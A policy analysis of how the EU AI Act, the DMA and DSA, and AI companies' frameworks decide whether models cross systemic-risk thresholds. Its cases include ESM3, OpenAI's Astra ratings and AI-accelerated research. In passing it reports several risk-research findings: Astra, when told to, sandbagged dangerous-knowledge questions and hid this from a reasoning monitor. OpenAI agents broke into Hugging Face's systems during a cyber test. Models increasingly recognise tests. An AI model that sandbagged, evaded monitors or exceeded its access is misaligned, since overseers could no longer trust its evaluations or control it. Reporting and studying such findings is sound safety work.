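The best worked example so far is hypothetical. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) ask whether ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, could count as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

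Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They based these judgments on the model's documentation, without running experiments, and they acknowledge that their scheme combines practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into a single step. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. Their assessment is a reason to investigate ESM3, but it is weak evidence for designating it.

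The criteria might come out as follows for the free version. The right-hand column is an illustration, not an official rating.

| Annex XIII criterion | ESM3, free version | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | no |
| Data set | 771 billion tokens | no |
| Training computation | far below 10^25 operations | no |
| Inputs and outputs | proteins; the annex mentions biological sequences | yes |
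| Benchmarks and evaluations | advanced at protein design, narrow elsewhere | disputed |
| Business users | unknown | unclear |
| End-users | unknown | unclear |

A count or an average of the criteria would probably give a no for ESM3. An "any" rule gives a yes, and so does a veto for models that help with biological weapons, if the evidence is sound. The result of a rule that puts capability first depends on whether the Commission compares ESM3 with the best models at designing proteins or with the best models at everything. An official could defend any of these rules as an overall assessment.

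The Commission would probably never reach the Annex XIII criteria, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The Act defines these by "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough, which supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support the opposite conclusion. Their indicative test is more than 10^23 training operations plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and it lists models of physical systems among its examples of models that are not general-purpose.

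The guidelines are not binding. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the criteria as an important but not decisive indicator, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. Still, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They suggest that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate the model. Preferably, it would also revise the guidelines' language requirement. A slower alternative is to amend the Act so that a model can meet Annex XIII without being general-purpose.

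Revising the language requirement may achieve less than the paper suggests. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for training the smallest version, ten times the guidelines' threshold. But 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10^21, so the higher number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version, which is free, falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 15, and would still do so if the language requirement were removed. The 98-billion-parameter version would meet the threshold, but it has safety filters.

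### Eleven criteria for high-risk uses

The Act has another open list, for a different purpose. It regulates AI systems put to certain high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list. Two conditions must both hold: the use falls within an area that the Act already covers, such as employment or education, and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider eleven criteria:

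- the system's purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
- the data it processes, especially sensitive data
- its autonomy, and whether a human can override it
- harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about harm
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- how far those people depend on the result and cannot opt out
- imbalances of power, and vulnerability
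- how easily someone can correct or reverse the result
- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- the protection that existing EU law already gives

This list also has no weights, but it suits its question better. Most of the eleven criteria concern harm and who would suffer it, while the seven in Annex XIII are mainly proxies for ability and spread. Benefits and existing legal protection count against a yes, so the Commission has to consider reasons on both sides. It also decides once for a whole class of systems, by amending the law, rather than singling out one company's product.

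Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, which can be the case when it meets any one of four conditions. The conditions are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. This rule for combining criteria is much clearer than the one for Annex XIII.

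The exemption's weakness is that the provider makes the first judgment on whether it applies, and the provider gains if the system is not classed as high-risk. The provider documents its assessment before selling the system and shows it to the authorities if they ask. Terms such as "narrow" and "preparatory" leave room for argument. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification under Article 6, which Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* calls the clearest indication yet of how regulators will interpret it. The duties for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often providers will use the exemption or how often they will be right.

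### An iPad and a chatbot

The Commission has more experience with open criteria under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. A company qualifies as a gatekeeper for a given service if it has a significant impact on the internal market, the service is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and the company's position is entrenched and durable. The law presumes that all three requirements are met when the company and the service reach certain numerical thresholds.

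Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, had fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU, so it did not reach the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission still opened an investigation in September 2023. For such cases the law lists seven elements, including company size, user numbers, network effects, economies of scale and lock-in (the difficulty of switching to a rival). In its opening decision, *Case DMA.100047* (2023), the Commission explains that it takes into account "some or all" of them, as far as they are relevant.

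The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings in December, received a reply in January, and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The official summary, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), covers the findings on each of the three requirements. Apple's turnover and market value showed a significant impact on the market. The gateway finding rested on the number of users, their willingness to pay, lock-in, network effects and economies of scale. Apple's position was entrenched because iPadOS had been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for over ten years. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, iPadOS narrowly missed the threshold for end users and exceeded the one for business users elevenfold.

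The three requirements make this decision easier to check than a designation under Annex XIII would be. Each piece of evidence supports a particular finding, and failing any one requirement would have ruled out designation. The weights within the gateway finding are still unstated, but Apple knew which finding it had to rebut with each argument. If a company meets all three requirements, the Commission "shall" designate it. Under the AI Act, the Commission reaches a single answer from seven criteria without intermediate findings, and it may decline to designate even if that answer is yes.

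A regulator applying open criteria can also decide against designation. In November 2025 Apple notified the Commission about its advertising and maps services, and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed ten weeks later, partly because few people in the EU use Apple Maps and Apple's share of online advertising there is very small, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026).

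Designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026 required far less evidence about risk than an overall assessment under the AI Act does. The European Commission designated it because of its number of users, and OpenAI had four months to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission made no finding on how capable or dangerous the chatbot was, since the law requires the company to assess the risks after designation.

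The advantage of this order is that the regulator can ask for information about a risk without first proving that the risk exists, though a company wrongly covered by a user threshold has to do some risk assessment. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A user threshold would cover Model C and never Model A, while the qualitative test used for iPadOS could at least cover a service that narrowly missed the threshold. Neither decision shows that the Commission can judge how dangerous a model is, because both laws are about size and market position, which are easier to observe.

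### How EU courts would review a designation

A provider that objects to a designation can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, normally within two months. The court would check the Commission's overall assessment for manifest error rather than carry out its own, as EU judges do when a decision depends on complex technical or economic judgments. A manifest error is one serious enough to make the conclusion implausible.

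This review is less lenient than it sounds. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. A designation could fail because the Commission miscounted users or ignored one of the seven criteria, but would be unlikely to fail just because the judges would have given autonomy less weight. Judges also decide questions of law themselves, so they would not have to defer to the Commission on whether reach alone is enough or which cut-off applies.

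Procedure matters more where discretion is wide. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission consulted a group of experts and then refused to let a university import an electron microscope free of duty. The Court of Justice found the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had no proper chance to put its case, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Commission would likewise have to examine an AI model carefully and impartially, hear the provider, and explain its decision.

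The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. The reasons must be clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but they need not address every argument. The Commission would have to explain, for example, why a model's capabilities outweighed its small number of users. It would probably not have to give numerical weights or show that it would use the same ones next time. Courts can therefore annul badly supported decisions without making the remaining ones consistent.

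Even a designation based on a single number can be challenged in court. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act by arguing that only customers who had seen offers from outside sellers should count. In 2025 the General Court rejected this argument because Zalando could not separate those customers from the rest of its 83 million users. That dispute was about one definition, while a challenge under Annex XIII could involve seven, as well as how the Commission combined them.

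Members of the public have much less access to the courts. Someone who thinks the Commission should have designated a model would almost certainly lack standing, since EU law normally requires a decision to affect the claimant directly and individually. The Commission therefore has reason to be careful about designating a model, because it could be sued, but the risk of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful about declining to designate one.

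### Flexibility or uncertainty

Carey argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by making it a permanent part of the law. The standard is always backward-looking because it follows the best existing models, so developers cannot know it in advance. The category is all or nothing, unlike the graded duties elsewhere in the Act. Because the law does not settle what systemic risk is, much of the content comes from a voluntary code that the regulated companies helped to write. He compares this with an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned whether catching the large fish was any better, since it left a weaker breeding stock.

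One argument for flexibility is that training computation is a weak proxy for risk. Hacker and colleagues note that the threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch heavily trained models that few institutions rely on. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, have made computation an even weaker proxy. If the Act had only the 10^25 test, the Commission could do nothing about a dangerous model trained with less computation.

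Carey agrees that computation is a poor proxy, so his criticism does not support relying on it alone. The disagreement is about what should supplement it. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk separately from deciding which models to regulate, and would base that decision on explicit thresholds, such as a minimum benchmark score, a release date or the size of the provider. They accept that some risky models would then go unregulated, in return for a clear rule and a lighter burden on small companies.

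Carey's argument is strongest as a reading of the text. He does not show that Annex XIII has led developers to delay or change their models, and it makes little difference to a company whose model was trained with well over 10^25 operations. The uncertainty mainly affects specialised models and those just below the threshold. But the benefits of flexibility are equally unproven, since the Commission does not appear to have used its power to designate models under the annex. Kaplow expected a standard to become more like a rule as precedents built up, and without decisions that process has not begun.

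The Commission could make the list more predictable without new legislation. Under Article 52, it can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria", through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It could add a threshold for end-users alongside the one for business users, or define a capability level for models that work with biological sequences. A complete set of weights would be legally riskier, because a delegated act may change only non-essential parts of a law, and a company could argue that the weights are essential because they decide who is regulated.

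## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a risk threshold

The Commission has not yet applied its seven criteria to a model, but AI companies have already judged many models against their own frameworks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a useful case because in 2026 it published several decisions with much of the evidence. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rules.

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and its decisions since then use the thresholds in version 2. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest level, but one model has since reached it, apparently without an update.

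### Five conditions for tracking a danger

OpenAI tracks a danger, which means testing major new models for it and preparing safeguards, if it meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
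- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

An area must meet every criterion to qualify, but satisfying any one of the conditions in the last criterion is enough to meet it. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research).

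The measurability criterion is the easiest to criticise because it excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a "research category", which gets less attention, and says that nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also put the ability to act for long periods without human direction in this category, because it had not yet fully worked out how that ability would lead to harm.

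The research categories do have some consequences. If a model reaches High (the level below Critical) in any tracked area, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm without a user telling it to.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, but EU rules still require the company to address it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian law, covers "harmful manipulation". The framework also sets a much lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI now has two sets of criteria for the same models, and they differ in which dangers they include.

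### From test scores to the chief executive

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during its development.

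OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as doubts about a test's quality. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

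According to OpenAI, the finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as the indicative scores. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may answer no without further work, but it doesn't have to. If some scores are above, the framework has no rule for how many are enough for a yes or which tests count most. This makes an indicative threshold weaker than the AI Act's presumption, under which a provider has to prove that its model is an exception.

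OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The people who weigh the evidence therefore depend for their appointments on the person who would have to delay a product if they found that a model had crossed a threshold.

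### One decision: Astra and cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the opinions of experts.

A model crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

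Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and set up monitoring for all uses in which the model acted through tools. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

#### The evidence

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, describe the evidence.

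Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result little weight because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public later. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found two flaws that nobody had reported.

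The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded with both. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version.

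In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

#### How OpenAI combined it

OpenAI explained in one sentence how it got from the evidence to its answer, saying that "all together" its investigation led it to conclude that Astra met the threshold. The system card's text gives indicative thresholds for the biology tests but not for the cyber benchmarks. OpenAI also did not explain how it weighed Irregular's negative finding against its own experts' positive one.

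It is reasonable to give the successes more weight, because one working attack proves that a model can carry out such an attack, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts reported two. Irregular's successes covered browsers, phones and cloud databases, but these count toward the threshold only if a system can qualify as hardened without being fully hardened. The framework defines neither "many" nor "hardened".

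OpenAI had interpreted the same wording the opposite way a few months earlier. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it judged that the GPT-5.6 models fell short of Critical because they could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not, on their own, complete an attack on a hardened target.

Later evidence supports the September decision. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated corporate network to test whether AI can mount new attacks on a hardened target. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests there before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These tests are close to the second condition in the threshold, while most of OpenAI's own evidence concerned the first.

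#### What followed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding. A Critical rating determines how strong the safeguards must be, and OpenAI judged that its existing safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists training to refuse harmful requests, encryption of the model's files, and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

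The release therefore depended on a second overall assessment of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This assessment is even less structured than the first. The advisory group considers the model's capability, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create, but the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule for Critical cyber models, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, but it said this was because its AI agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding. By then it had new security requirements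 for training, which could count as the specified safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are adequate, so the rule is less restrictive than it sounds.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. This decision was easier than the previous one, because once OpenAI had rated one model Critical, it would have been hard to give a more capable successor a lower rating. Kaplow described this effect of precedent.

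OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Outsiders can now see which tests OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not how much weight it gives each one.

### "Shown to have crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

OpenAI's August and September statements about Astra used different standards of proof. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. It will answer no if a yes requires tests to have shown the ability (perhaps a probability above 90%), but yes if a no requires ruling the ability out (perhaps a probability below 5%). The two standards give different answers for any probability between 5% and 90%. The right cutoff depends on how bad a wrong yes is compared with a wrong no.

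The two standards also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. A company that has to show a model is dangerous gains from testing badly, because poor tests mean the model is judged not to have crossed the threshold. If the company has to rule the danger out instead, poor tests mean the model is judged to have crossed it, so the company has a reason to pay for better ones.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra for biological weapons is a clear example of the "cannot be ruled out" standard. The High threshold asks whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and based the indicative thresholds on experts' performance. Because the model often refused to answer, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The results in OpenAI's system card were:

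| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its actual answers and a third, on the multiple-choice test, only after OpenAI adjusted the score for refusals. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what the model knows, so it is suitable for ruling out a capability but is poor evidence that the model has one. OpenAI also thought that two of the three tests Astra passed might be too easy for current models to be informative. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily" treated as High, and added that laboratory studies with real people might change this.

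A low score on tests like these helps rule out the danger, because a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it. However, a high score does not show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. As models improve, they reach the top scores on one test after another, and the company can no longer use those tests to rule out the danger. It then has to build harder tests, pay for laboratory studies or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

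OpenAI concluded from low test scores that GPT-6 Astra had not crossed the Critical biology threshold, which concerns a model's ability to help experts with new threats and to complete laboratory work without human help. The model scored below the indicative threshold on each of four newer tests. Those indicative thresholds are uncertain, however. For three of the tests, OpenAI admitted that choosing a threshold was difficult and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

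A low score rules out a danger only if the model was trying to do well. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hides its ability unprompted, but it makes any "no" based on low scores less secure.

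### What the EU's code of practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must decide whether each systemic risk from their model is acceptable, and must publish a summary of their approach if that is necessary to reduce the risks.

For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty. For instance, testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, the model may improve later, or people may get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not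 simply go ahead with development or release.

The Code sets no limit on acceptable risk, no size for the safety margin and no weights for the evidence, but the margin does push companies towards the stricter standard of proof. OpenAI's example of its own margin, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. The framework then repeats the phrase about holistic judgment and the totality of evidence, so signing the Code did not lead OpenAI to publish a rule for combining the evidence.

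OpenAI's published tiers also seem to fall short of the Code in two places. First, OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. The Code requires tiers for four listed risks, including harmful manipulation, and allows alternatives only for other risks. Second, the highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, which Astra has reached, so no tier is left above it. The published document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have added tiers since May 2026.

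### Three answers about AI-accelerated research

In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each judged whether AI was speeding up AI research. A speedup matters for safety because it leaves less time to discover and deal with new dangers.

| Company | What the threshold or finding is about | Main evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | whether a model helps as much as a skilled research engineer assisting every researcher | tests on research tasks | no for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, yes for GPT-6.2 Astra |
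| Anthropic | accelerated progress, either observed or expected | expected future models and the overall rate of progress | yes |
| Google DeepMind | acceleration that has already happened | an internal capability index and the human share of coding work | no significant speed-up |

#### OpenAI: tasks as a substitute for impact

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold concerns the whole organisation's output, but the published tests measure separate tasks.

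The most realistic test for GPT-6 Astra used 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI rated it below High overall. Other tests included speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted that success at that scale does not show that a model could run the training of a frontier model.

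About eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The High rating added no specific requirement for Astra, because the framework's only one at that level is a security standard that Astra already had to meet under its biology and cyber ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes some extra steps that OpenAI took on monitoring and alignment. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on AI safety reports, praised OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging", but doubted that the steps would be enough when they mattered most.

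A yes at Critical would have far greater consequences, because the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. One way to meet that threshold is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration can be confirmed only after it has gone on for months. The alternative is a "leading indicator", an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

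#### Anthropic: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. The 2025 version of its policy set the threshold at about two years' worth of progress in a single year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

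Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR's assessment influenced the decision, but does not prove it.

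Because Anthropic uses expectations, it can prepare before the acceleration has fully happened, which avoids the delay in OpenAI's lagging indicator. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a test score. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen that evidence, so its estimate is more useful than Anthropic's word alone, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

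The filing's purpose is another reason for caution. Companies tend to disclose risks generously in an S-1 because investors can sue over omissions, and rapid progress also attracts investors. Both probably made it easier for the company to publish a yes.

#### Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

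The index is better evidence than the human share of coding, which measures how far AI has replaced people rather than how fast the work goes. An engineer who directs every change may still finish twice as many as before. The explanation for Gemini 4 Argon is also a judgment, since a company that uses more computing power and more AI help at the same time will find it hard to separate their effects.

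Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the first research threshold only if its use had already made AI progress substantially faster. If progress has been steady, the answer under such a rule is no, whatever the company expects next year. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless the situation changed within a few weeks or AI contributed a lot without making overall progress much faster.

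These answers depend on how each company words its threshold, so they do not show which company has the fastest research. METR's estimate of a doubling may meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, even allowing for the different starting periods. Google DeepMind could also answer no today but yes under Anthropic's wording if it expects its next models to speed up research enough.

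### Why companies keep discretion, and what critics object to

Test scores can mislead, which is the best argument against treating them as decisive. OpenAI says its holistic judgment considers, among other things, whether a test's method is sound. Astra got a perfect score on the public cyber benchmark but had probably seen some of the material, and a fixed rule would have counted the score anyway. OpenAI also retired a biology test after finding that some earlier versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a computer setting, a flaw that no formula written in advance would have covered.

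OpenAI's other reason is that tests show only the minimum a model can do. Users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so a score slightly below an indicative threshold is weak evidence of safety. An assessor with discretion can allow for this. A formula with a lower cut-off could too, but someone would have to choose how much lower.

Critics object that discretion leaves the company with few firm commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, found that version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not set a level of assurance. This objection fits the Astra decision well, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much remaining risk would have stopped the release, although outsiders can at least compare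 the description of the capability threshold with the evidence.

Mowshowitz worries more about the evidence itself. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, adding up the same scores with a published formula would not help much, and an overall assessment would rest on worse evidence each year, even if the people making it are careful and honest.

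OpenAI's published decisions in 2026 mostly suggest that it did not use its discretion to avoid inconvenient answers. It rated Astra Critical in cyber despite Irregular's negative finding, and High in biology on doubtful tests. This counts only somewhat in its favour, because the cyber rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release without preventing either. OpenAI has not yet had to give an answer that would keep a finished model off the market. Outsiders also could not distinguish a dangerous model that a company had wrongly judged to be below a threshold from a safe one.

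OpenAI could make its decisions easier to check while keeping its discretion, including the freedom to reject a contaminated result. It could publish an indicative threshold for every cyber test before running it, say how many hardened systems count as "many", and explain any decision that doesn't match the scores.

The framework already has a similar provision for competition. If another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other company. OpenAI still makes those judgments itself, but outsiders would know about them and could dispute the reasons.

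## How people use lists of criteria: evidence from courts, insurers and prediction studies

OpenAI publishes its test results and its answers, but outsiders cannot see how its advisory group gets from one to the other. American trademark judges also work from lists of criteria without weights, but they are easier to study because they usually write down their finding on each criterion.

A company that sues over a rival's brand name has to show that consumers are likely to confuse the two brands. Each regional federal appeals court has its own list of six to thirteen criteria for deciding this. Nearly all the lists include the similarity of the names or logos, how closely related the products are, the strength of the plaintiff's brand, evidence that consumers have already confused the brands, and whether the defendant meant to cause confusion. Courts often say that no single criterion is decisive,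 and in most regions a judge who skips one risks reversal on appeal. In 1990, the appeals judge Frank Easterbrook complained that a similar list in another area of law let judges "slice and dice to taste".

### Two or three criteria decide most trademark cases

Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, collected the 331 reported federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 in which judges made substantial use of one of these lists. For each opinion, he recorded who won and whether the judge thought each criterion pointed towards confusion, against it, or neither way. His main analysis covers the 192 opinions that followed either a trial without a jury or a request for a temporary ban on the defendant's brand.

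He then looked for the shortest series of questions that would reproduce the judges' answers. Similarity alone gave the right answer in 173 of the 192 opinions, or 90%. Always guessing that the plaintiff won would have been right 53% of the time. Similarity and closeness of products together reached 96%, and the best series of five questions reached 97%:

| Question, in order | Opinions settled | What happened |
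|---|---|---|
| Similarity does not point to confusion? | 71 | plaintiff lost all 71 |
| Otherwise, did the defendant mean to confuse? | 65 | plaintiff won all 65 |
| Otherwise, have consumers already been confused? | 21 | plaintiff won all 21 |
| Otherwise, are the products far apart? | 13 | plaintiff lost 12 |
| Otherwise, is the plaintiff's brand strong? | 12 | plaintiff won 11 |
| None of these | 10 | plaintiff lost 6 |

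On average, 2.2 criteria were enough to sort an opinion, although the lists averaged 7.5 criteria. The judges said they weighed all the criteria together, but a finding that the brands were not similar worked as a veto. Similarity also worked more like a threshold than a weight. When the products competed, plaintiffs won 88% of cases with identical brands and 81% of cases with merely similar ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

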